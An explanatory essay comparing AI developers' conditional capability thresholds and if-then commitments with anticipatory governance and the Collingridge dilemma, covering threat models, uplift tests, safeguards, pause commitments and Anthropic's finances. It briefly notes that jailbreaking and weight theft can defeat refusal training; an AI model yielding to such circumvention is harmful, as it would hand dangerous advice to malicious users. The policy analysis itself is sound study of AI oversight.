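# Conditional capability thresholds for AI as a form of anticipatory governance

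## What are conditional capability thresholds, and what is anticipatory governance?

A conditional capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, specified in advance, at which the developer must have extra safeguards in place. Since 2023, several of the largest AI companies have published documents built on such thresholds, usually with a promise to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready. When the companies began writing them, they believed that no model yet had the abilities in question. Planning of this kind has a longer history outside AI. In the 2000s, scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another, developed an approach called anticipatory governance around nanotechnology. The company documents also try to govern a technology ahead of time, but whether they count as anticipatory governance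 depends on what the companies and STS scholars each mean by preparing for the future.

### How an if-then commitment works

A capability threshold is part of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with the model-testing nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), defined it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If necessary, the developer delays release or further development until the mitigations are in place. The commitment has five parts: a threat model, a threshold, a test, a set of safeguards, and a rule for what happens when the safeguards are missing.

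A threat model is the assumed path from a model's ability to a particular harm. In Karnofsky's example, a model stands in for a human expert who advises on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise now, and fewer still would want to use it to kill. He cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a published genome, but warns that others might think the number is lower. If a chatbot could give the same advice, the number of experts would no longer limit how many people could get it. The path also depends on two conditions outside the model. Remote advice has to be enough to get a novice through the laboratory work, which researchers were still trying to test in 2024, and governments must not have blocked the path in another way, such as by restricting DNA synthesis.

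Karnofsky's threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he describes someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 per cent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Nearly all of this definition describes a person and an outcome rather than the software. Such a threshold tracks uplift, meaning how much access to a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task.

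Uplift has to be measured against a baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the companies' documents, reproduces two baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed. If the companies instead compared each new model with the chatbots already on sale, a series of small improvements could take the industry past a dangerous level without any one model showing much uplift.

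The ideal test of whether a model had reached the threshold would give capable amateurs basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, tell both groups to make and release a weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky considers progressively weaker substitutes. Amateurs could work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems. A human expert could play the part of a future AI over a chat channel, so that researchers learn at which steps advice helps most. Or the model could answer questions about biology and chemistry, which is inexpensive and made up most of the testing in 2024.

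A model that does badly on inexpensive tests such as exam questions probably cannot coach a novice through making a weapon, but a good score doesn't show that it can. The results can also mislead. A model can look weak if the testers prompted it badly, or strong if its training data contained the answers. Developers therefore build in a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms), and the company aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where a model would trip the tests and the point where it would have the dangerous ability.

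The example needs two safeguards because refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, has two weaknesses. Users can get around it with certain patterns of dialogue, which is called jailbreaking, and anyone who has the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, can remove the refusals. Karnofsky therefore has the developer promise to release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and to store it where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. The release safeguards pass if a red team, people whose job is to break the protections, can't get the advice. Security is harder to check because a single weakness can undo the other protections.

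If the developer cannot do all this in time, then in Karnofsky's version it should neither release the model nor even store it, which in practice means stopping development at the first warning signs. He does allow for an "escape clause", quoting wording that METR had suggested, which makes the commitment depend on what other companies do. A developer that sees rivals pressing on with comparably dangerous models, and has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, might continue, while telling its staff, its board and the government that what it is doing is no longer safe.

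Conditional thresholds are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous models within a year or two can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive, because the sceptics expect it to require little beyond testing.

### Where the policies came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. Documents that set out these thresholds, tests and safeguards are generally called frontier safety policies, though companies use different names for their own. Anthropic defined its thresholds as ascending "AI safety levels", loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It committed to pause whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for the next level.

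OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. This first version listed possible safeguards but, as Karnofsky noted, did not say which went with which level and left the company to decide case by case.

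Support also came from outside the companies. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by twenty-five researchers in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on governments to adopt "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", so that strict rules would take effect if progress was fast and relax if it was slow. Companies' commitments would fill the gap until regulation was ready, and should be "detailed and independently scrutinized".

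In the same month, May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul and agreed to publish policies of their own. Unlike the company documents, the Seoul text uses "threshold" to mean the point at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, become intolerable. This is a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. Capability is easier to test for than risk, but it is only a proxy for risk, because the same ability may be tolerable if DNA orders are screened and intolerable if they are not. The signatories also agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and to explain how they had chosen them.

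Four more companies have joined since Seoul. By December 2025, when METR last counted, twelve developers had published a frontier safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. All nine also set conditions for halting either release or development, but only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) set conditions for halting both. A company can therefore have a frontier safety policy without having made an if-then commitment in the full sense. The policies most often address help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers keep revising them, so these counts may change.

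### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance owes its start to the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, in which Congress required the US nanotechnology programme to study its effects on society, bring societal concerns into laboratory research and take regular public input. In response, the National Science Foundation invited bids for a research centre and then split the money. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and a sister centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. The Arizona centre opened in October 2005, according to nanoHUB's *Toward Anticipatory Governance*. It set out to follow a proposal in *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) to join social research to scientific work from the outset, instead of assessing the results afterwards.

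David Guston, a political scientist at the centre, gave the approach its standard definition in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He defines anticipatory governance as a broad-based capacity, extended through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The quoted phrase alludes to the Collingridge dilemma: nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, and later they are too hard to change. On this definition, anticipatory governance is an ability of a whole society, so no single organisation or document can provide it.

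In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) uses "anticipation" in a special sense. He traces it to the Latin for taking possession of something beforehand, and rejects "predict", "expect" and "foresee" as synonyms. He connects it with "capability" and "capacity", but he means the capability of people and institutions, whereas a capability threshold refers to the capability of an AI system.

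Anticipatory governance consists of foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means developing several plausible futures for people to deliberate over, rather than relying on one. The Arizona researchers wrote short scenes of life with nanotechnologies that did not yet exist, had scientists check them for technical errors and gave them to classes to discuss. They also ran scenario workshops with laboratories. One laboratory was developing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared, and Guston reports that the workshop led its scientists to change their research focus. The group came to suspect that plausibility might complement or even replace probability as a way of judging possible futures.

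Engagement means a two-way exchange of information with the public. The largest attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of spring 2008, in which lay citizens at six sites across the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement, on the model of the Danish consensus conference. Guston took it as proof that ordinary people can reach discerning judgements about an emerging technology, though he granted that critics had reasonable doubts about its online part and the demands it made on participants.

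Integration puts social scientists and humanists to work alongside scientists and engineers. One project placed researchers in twenty laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, with ten doctoral students trained to do more than observe. They discussed research decisions with the scientists as the work went on, and typical findings included greater reflexive awareness among the scientists and changes in laboratory practice. (Reflexivity, a favourite word in this literature, is an institution's examination of its own purposes, assumptions and limits, and not only of its methods.)

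The handbook chapter that set out the scheme was *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008). In it, Barben, Fisher and colleagues argued that the activities work only together, because citizens need scenarios to deliberate about, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public values to bring those values into their work there. The aim, in their words as quoted in Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014), is to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that new technologies raise.

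Guston acknowledged that, as of 2010, the centre's job was to show that such a capacity could exist. He did not know who would run a citizens' forum meant to influence policy directly, and the funding programme was due to end. The scheme did not oblige a laboratory to stop if a workshop found something alarming. On that point, an if-then commitment requires more of its signatory than anticipatory governance did.

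Nothing about the form of an if-then commitment rules it out as anticipatory governance. Guston places governance between the extremes of "doing" and "banning", and lists licences, liability, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct among the options in between. A promise to test a model and hold it back under stated conditions would fit easily among them.

### Responsible innovation and an early bridge to AI

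By the 2010s much of this work had moved under a broader heading, responsible innovation, or responsible research and innovation where the European Union took it up as policy. The ideas are older than the labels, as Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, concede. The most influential statement is a 2013 paper by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who defined responsible innovation as a shared duty to look after the future by the way people steer research today, and gave it four dimensions:

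- Anticipation: exploring diverse futures, social as well as technical.
- Inclusion: bringing the views and interests of a wide range of people into decisions.
- Reflexivity: being aware of the assumptions behind one's own work.
- Responsiveness: doing things differently as a result.

Anticipation is close to the Arizona group's foresight, and inclusion to its engagement.

An early application of anticipatory governance to AI came from the same university. Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State, used the four dimensions to assess the efforts then under way to govern AI. Guston chaired the examining committee, and Erik Fisher, a co-author of the 2008 chapter, sat on it. Brundage judged the efforts weak. Forecasts of AI's future had no common method and rarely built on one another, and the field had nothing like the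 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which elicits and compares expert views. On reflexivity, Brundage pointed to a survey in which AI researchers wrongly assumed that their colleagues shared their expectations about timing. On inclusion, he compared the White House's 2016 AI workshops, which were mostly lectures followed by questions, with a NASA exercise in which a representative sample of the public worked through scenarios about asteroids and questioned experts. On responsiveness, he found that the field had produced many principles but few changes in researchers' daily work.

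Brundage then tried three methods for doing better (scenario planning, expert elicitation and formal modelling) and judged the results mixed. The scenario workshop ran out of time, and an agent-based model of AI development gave him a lot of trouble. The dissertation predates if-then commitments by four years and does not propose them. The nearest thing in it is the staged release of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI put out in 2019 in successively more powerful versions. Brundage was directly involved in that decision. Releasing the model in stages let the company learn from the weaker versions and kept open the option of stopping. As Brundage describes it, though, OpenAI did not name in advance any ability that would have halted the next stage. He also warned that if only a small group took up his methods, "group-think and elitism" would follow, and the benefits of better anticipation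 would go to that group and not to the wider public.

Few people connected capability thresholds with anticipatory governance. Brundage had already observed that discussions of responsible innovation and of AI governance ran mostly independently, and the threshold literature fits that pattern. Karnofsky's notes cite company policies, AI papers and work on biosecurity, but nothing from science and technology studies. Anthropic based its levels on those used in biosafety, and Bengio and colleagues looked to aviation, medical devices and defence software for models of good practice. Thresholds therefore come from safety engineering, while anticipatory governance comes from attempts to open up science to the people it affects.

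Capability thresholds and anticipatory governance have different origins, which suggests what STS scholars will criticize about thresholds, although separate traditions can arrive at the same practice. First, thresholds rely on prediction, because somebody has to say in advance which abilities will be dangerous and how they could lead to harm, whereas anticipation in Guston's sense doesn't commit to a single future. Second, developers design the thresholds, so the firm with the most to gain from a model also chooses which dangers to test for, writes the tests and interprets the results. Third, the public doesn't deliberate over thresholds, so experts decide which futures deserve attention. This could narrow the range of possibilities considered, which Aykut and colleagues, in an editorial for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, count among the risks of anticipatory expertise in general.

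## Do if-then commitments answer the Collingridge dilemma?

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still redirect it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes Collingridge on this point: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are plain, people and firms depend on the technology and, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

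The dilemma combines a knowledge problem and a control problem, and solving one does not solve the other. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a society has adequate knowledge when it can tell which interventions would reduce a risk, what they would cost and what new risks they would create. Adequate control requires technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and enough political support to act. A government can therefore understand a harm and still be unable to stop it. Eguiluz and colleagues give the example of automated credit scoring and welfare screening, which are hard to contest or revise once institutions have built them into their routines.

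If-then commitments go some way towards solving the knowledge problem. What they do for the control problem is much less clear.

### Collingridge's own remedy

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe two ways out of the dilemma, better forecasting and regulation flexible enough to follow events. They pursue the first by putting volunteers into simulations of technologies that do not exist yet and measuring how they behave. In their Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, although nobody could yet buy such a car. They admit that today's volunteers may not represent future users well.

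Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people inevitably make mistakes, and asked which technologies are easy to correct after one. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reconstruct his answer from across his books. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody can predict this cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a society loses less money if it changes its mind. He also favoured decisions that are "insensitive to error", where people can find and fix a mistake quickly and lose little by having made it. For the same reason, he preferred several technical options to one, and many small units to a few large ones.

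Genus and Stirling think that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they use the rest of Collingridge's work. These scholars usually keep his advice to monitor a technology for errors but leave out the politics. Collingridge followed Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who held that policy improves through small changes and constant adjustment among the groups it affects. Collingridge even said that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take step by step. Genus and Stirling draw from this six qualities to look for in a technology: inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. Anyone can check for these now, without predicting what the technology will do later. They also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how such people would gain any influence over a powerful industry,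 and that his small steps fit poorly with problems like climate change that seem to call for large and rapid ones.

Collingridge's remedy, which relies on learning from mistakes, faces a different difficulty with the harms that capability thresholds address. People have to survive a mistake to learn from it, and the release of an engineered pathogen is far from a minor error that can be corrected quickly. Taken strictly, his rule might imply that nobody should build a technology that could cause such a disaster. Developers have instead looked for a signal that comes before the harm.

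### Agreeing on the response in advance

Under an if-then commitment, a developer chooses its response to a dangerous ability before that ability exists, while little money depends on the choice. It applies the response only when tests suggest that the ability now exists.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made this case in 2024, arguing that if-then commitments are already evidence-based because no restriction applies until a test gives a reason for it. It was responding to critics of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety commitments. Many of these critics wanted "evidence-based" policy instead, and since nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur make a bioweapon, there seemed to be nothing to regulate.

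Some of the researchers calling for evidence-based policy had themselves proposed a similar approach, a blueprint for AI policy that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible responses. The blueprint is broader than a company's commitment because it concerns public policy and its conditions include demonstrated harms as well as model capabilities. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be reasonable for fraud, because the authorities can still respond after the first cases. For a weapon that could kill millions, the demonstrated harm is the very event the policy is meant to prevent, so only the conditions about capabilities are useful.

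In 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, named a related problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. In Collingridge's account, waiting is harmful because the technology becomes entrenched, whereas in the evidence dilemma it is harmful because AI can improve faster than people can gather evidence and react, which would be true even if nobody depended on AI. Legal scholars have an older name for the government's share of this lag, the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

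If-then commitments suit the evidence dilemma well. If a legislature needs 24 months to pass a law after a model crosses a threshold, as Transformer supposed, a response that the company or the government has already agreed on saves those months. The commitments answer the Collingridge dilemma less well, because they don't stop anyone from investing in the technology while waiting for the test result.

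The European Union's AI Act, which Eguiluz and colleagues read as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, sets stricter duties for systems in fields such as employment, healthcare and education. Unlike if-then commitments, these duties apply whether or not a model has shown a dangerous ability. The Act's flexibility comes partly from regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which the authorities can suspend or end an experiment that threatens health, safety or rights.

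### An illustration of the costs

A calculation with illustrative numbers helps to show when the conditional approach is worthwhile. Suppose that restricting a model now forgoes benefits worth C = 10, that the harm, if not prevented, causes a loss of L = 200, and that the dangerous ability arrives with probability p = 0.3. Monitoring costs m = 1. Let s be the probability that the developer makes the promised response when the ability arrives, which requires it both to notice the ability and to keep its word. Assume that the response always prevents the harm and that the harm always follows without it.

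Restricting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting and doing nothing costs 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average. The commitment costs

m + p[(1 − s)L + sC].

The part in square brackets covers what happens once the ability has arrived: either the developer fails to respond and the harm costs 200, or it responds and the restriction costs 10. With s = 0.95, this part comes to 10 + 9.5 = 19.5, and the whole commitment costs 1 + 0.3 × 19.5 = 6.85. That is less than the cost of restricting now, because in seven cases out of ten the ability never arrives and the only cost is monitoring. With s = 0.76, the commitment costs 17.68, which is far less than doing nothing but more than restricting now. The commitment and restricting now cost the same when s is about 0.89.

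Reliability matters this much because the harm is so much larger than the cost of preventing it. A commitment that never failed would cost 4, which is 6 less than restricting now, but a fall of less than eleven percentage points in s would eliminate that saving. The comparison slightly favors early restriction by assuming that it always works. If early restriction failed one time in twenty, it would cost 13, and the break-even value of s would drop to about 0.84.

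Collingridge would probably have distrusted the exercise. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that methods which turn ignorance into aggregated probabilities are deeply misleading. Nobody has a good estimate of p or L for an AI catastrophe. His own questions bear more on the other terms in the formula, which are how likely the developer is to respond and what the response would cost by then. Both depend on what the developer does between making the promise and seeing the test result.

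### Entrenchment in the meantime

The illustration used the same cost for restricting a model now and restricting it later, but Collingridge argued that restricting later costs more. If the restriction costs 20 once the ability has arrived, the commitment has to be about 94 per cent reliable to beat restricting now. If it costs 30, even a perfectly reliable commitment only matches the expected cost of restricting now. The table gives the expected cost of the commitment in each case, compared with 10 for restricting now.

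| Chance of the promised response (s) | Late restriction costs 10 | Late restriction costs 20 | Late restriction costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.95 | 6.85 | 9.70 | 12.55 |
| 0.76 | 17.68 | 19.96 | 22.24 |

Anthropic's finances illustrate how fast the cost of late control can grow. In 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had revenue of $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33 billion. When Anthropic first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, a pause would have put very little revenue at risk.

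Anthropic's contracts for computing power have grown too. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, made public its plans to sell shares. An amendment on 2 November listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and another on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total may change again, since the company is still revising the document and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Purchase commitments alone rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

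Anthropic owes much of this money whatever happens to its models. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must make these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that an earlier confidential draft described a smaller programme of $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic classed as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

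Other parts of the total are less certain. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, and Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from March.

These contracts would probably not prevent a pause of a few months. At the end of September, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owes under the contracts over the following year. It also runs all its work on one shared pool of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its customers want more than it can supply. If it stopped training a new model, it could presumably use much of the freed capacity to serve existing models to paying customers.

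A pause of a year or two would be harder to sustain. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. The company has to keep growing to pay for them, and it probably could not do that for long without releasing better models. A halt to development would interrupt training, research and internal use, which already account for at least two-thirds of its computing costs.

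Collingridge described a similar pattern in the energy industry, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners fear a shortage, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Anthropic has much the same incentive to overbuild. It books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand outran supply in the third quarter of 2026, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. It has therefore already paid for ordering too little, while any cost of ordering too much lies years away. The parallel is imperfect, since Anthropic's customers wanted the capacity before it existed. But the resulting industry has several of the features that Collingridge found in technologies that are expensive to correct, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.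 These include long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

### Competition between developers

Entrenchment makes a late response harder, and competition makes a developer less likely to respond at all. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge treated competition as a separate obstacle to changing course. Once firms or countries all expect the same future, they compete to reach it first and stop considering other options.

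The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds this attitude throughout the prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can take over AI research. If he is right about the business plan, the company would depend commercially on automating AI research, which is one of the dangers that frontier safety policies most often cover and which policies like Anthropic's treat as grounds for extra safeguards.

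This means that s in the cost illustration is not fixed. It probably falls as rivals catch up, and a developer is most likely to cross a threshold with its newest and most valuable model. The policies partly allow for this. METR's escape clause lets a developer continue if its competitors are doing so, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in its 2026 revision.

Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection from its shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could cite that duty to justify an expensive pause. They could probably also cite it to justify not pausing, on the grounds that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

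### What early preparation can change

Supporters of if-then commitments can accept all this and reply that a commitment makes a late response easier. A developer that has set a threshold well in advance has a reason to build its misuse filters and secure its model weights before it needs them. If the tests then come back positive, it can switch on existing protections, as some developers did in 2025 with their safeguards against biological misuse, instead of having to choose between stopping and continuing unprotected. In Collingridge's terms, the early work lowers the control cost.

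Suppose, in the illustration, that entrenchment would raise the cost of late restriction to 30, but early work on safeguards brings it back down to 10 and adds 2 to the cost of monitoring. With s = 0.95, the commitment then costs 8.85 instead of 12.55 and is again cheaper than restricting now. Preparation probably also raises s, because a company is more likely to keep a promise when keeping it still allows a product launch.

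If-then commitments answer the dilemma best where good safeguards exist and a developer can add them to a finished model. Where nobody knows of an adequate safeguard, the developer has promised to stop. Early research might find a safeguard in time, but otherwise the developer bears all the losses from stopping, including any that entrenchment has added. The method of release also matters, because a developer can restrict a model on its own servers at any time but cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

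Genus and Stirling also take from Collingridge a distinction between corrigibility and controllability. Corrigibility is how easily people can fix particular errors in a technology. Controllability is how effectively, cheaply and quickly the wider society can change the technology's direction. Filters and security that are ready on time make AI more corrigible but do little for its controllability, and by making the present course safer they may even strengthen the case for staying on it. Genus and Stirling have a similar worry about responsible innovation, whose weaker forms focus more on carrying out a chosen path than on choosing one. A supporter of thresholds could fairly answer that the commitments were never meant to let society choose the path, and that preventing a mass-casualty attack would be very valuable even if the path stayed the same.

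A threshold can itself be an error that needs fixing. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine the accepted limit for safe exposure. That limit was wrong. AI developers can correct a mistaken threshold far more easily, by publishing a new version of the policy, but they can also relax a threshold this way merely because it has become expensive.

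## Do thresholds depend on predicting the future?

Kehoe could measure lead in living people, but whoever writes a capability threshold has to say which abilities will be dangerous before any model has them. STS scholars distrust claims to know such things in advance. Supporters of thresholds answer that a threshold doesn't need a forecast, because it is triggered when the danger is close, whenever that is. This is a good answer about timing, but a threshold also rests on other assumptions about the future, and some of these have already caused trouble in biology.

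### Anticipation without prediction

Guston defined anticipatory governance as a capacity, not a forecast, and the other founders of the approach also kept prediction out of it. Urueña (2022) quotes their texts in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, including the 2008 handbook chapter. That chapter distinguishes foresight from forecasting because forecasters aim at accuracy and show an "allegiance to technological determinism", the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, a chapter of advice for governments, cites Guston for the same distinction and describes anticipation as asking questions about plausible futures in order to act in the present.

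One reason for the distrust of forecasting is that forecasters have to reduce uncertainty to a manageable level, which is often impossible for a new technology, especially for its effects on how people live. The other reason is political. Forecasts usually assume that present institutions and trends will continue. Urueña argues that because nobody examines this assumption, forecasts can quietly help preserve the status quo.

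Urueña sorts anticipation into four modes, according to what people do with a picture of the future. In the predictivist mode, they take it as what will probably happen and prepare for it. In the strategic mode, they treat it as a target to reach or avoid and work out what would cause it. In the exploratory mode, they compare several pictures to see how differently things might go, and in the critical-hermeneutic mode, they ask who drew a picture and what assumptions it rests on. Anticipatory governance relies mostly on the exploratory and critical modes, and its founders explicitly excluded the predictivist one.

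Frontier safety policies are closest to the strategic mode. A threat model describes a chain of causes leading to a future the developer wants to avoid, and the threshold marks the point in that chain where the developer promises to intervene. The plan does not have to predict when that point will be reached, but it fails if the chain is wrong.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Later writers keep returning to an objection made by the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) in *If and Then*. He criticized a habit in the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement of starting a sentence with a technology that might one day exist and ending it with a consequence that demands attention now. This makes the improbable look inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He called this foreshortening the conditional.

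His clearest example is life extension. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will soon deliver immortality is already complicit in murder.

Nordmann describes several ways in which people drop the "if", and two of them are common in discussions of AI. One is extrapolating an exponential curve. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40. According to the draft minutes of an expert workshop, if this trend continued, the speed of natural speech "might be achieved by 2020". Nordmann pointed out that getting faster at spelling out letters by concentrating hard need not lead to transmitting thoughts. The other is reversing the burden of proof. He quotes the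 philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2006 that since nobody could rule out human-level AI by 2050, people ought to consider the possibility. Nordmann thought that anyone who wants society to prepare for something should first produce evidence that it is coming.

An if-then commitment has the same grammar as the sentences Nordmann disliked, but it mostly avoids their fault because the developer restricts nothing until a test gives a reason to. Nordmann's comparison with climate change supports this reading. A warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if current trends continue is also an "if" sentence, but it led people to investigate whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, which are both questions about the present. He remarks that nobody called for an ethics of life underwater. Capability tests similarly direct attention to what the current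 model can do.

Developers still start testing and building safeguards before the condition is met, and a company that publishes a threshold signals that it regards the ability as a serious prospect. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and he would have asked what else the same people could have been working on.

Nordmann later extended the criticism to anticipatory governance itself. *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* argues that preparing for the future requires no knowledge of it, not even tentative knowledge. Firefighters can train for an airliner hitting a nuclear power station because versions of the event have happened, and they are learning what can go wrong in the world as it already is. He calls this the future in a "trivial" sense, which also includes rising sea levels, grave as they are. A future that is new in a deeper sense would have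 different people in it, with values that had changed along with their technologies, and he thinks it is incoherent to try to anticipate that. Trying can also lead people to overlook older technologies, as when energy experts who were looking ahead to the newest science missed the rise of fracking, an old idea. Nordmann also objects to treating the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to solve, because he thinks anyone who claims to know the right moment to intervene is claiming to control history.

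He recommends vigilance instead of foresight: watching the consequences of decisions as they appear, learning from history, and building institutions that cope well with surprises. In *From foresight to hindsight*, one of several published replies, Wilsdon supports this emphasis on history and asks what skills and organisations policymakers would need to act on it.

Frontier safety policies cover both of the kinds of future he distinguishes. Help with biological weapons is largely the familiar kind. Experts who could give the advice already exist, laboratories already build viruses from published genomes, and a chatbot that coached a novice would be a new route to a known kind of crime. The automation of AI research is much harder to describe as familiar. Developers who set a threshold for it worry that AI systems could improve one another faster than people can follow, a scenario very far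 from the firefighters' training exercise.

### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in ethics and counted thought experiments as a form of it. Nordmann answered that thought experiments are openly hypothetical, and that his complaint was about people who forget that their speculation is hypothetical.

A simpler defence is that the attention a danger deserves depends on its severity as well as its likelihood. In the cost illustration above, where the loss was 200, monitoring cost 1 and the promised response came 95 per cent of the time, the commitment beats doing nothing once the chance of the dangerous ability exceeds about 0.55 per cent. Judging that the chance is higher than that doesn't require a confident forecast. But if the imagined loss is large enough, the same reasoning justifies monitoring almost any danger, which revives Nordmann's objection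 to shifting the burden of proof. Developers can't monitor everything conceivable, so they still have to judge which dangers are credible.

Scholars of anticipation mostly replied that Nordmann had misdescribed what they do. Urueña reports that Cynthia Selin, one of the Arizona researchers, regretted his lack of background in futures studies, a field that has long distinguished between the ways people use the future. Marianne Boenink argued that carefully written scenarios show how contingent the future is. Urueña adds that Nordmann accused speculative ethics, never anticipatory governance, of turning possibilities into facts, and concludes that his worries are a reason to do more anticipation of the critical kind. This is a persuasive defence of scenario workshops, but it does little for capability thresholds, because threat modellers choose one path to harm and build a test around it.

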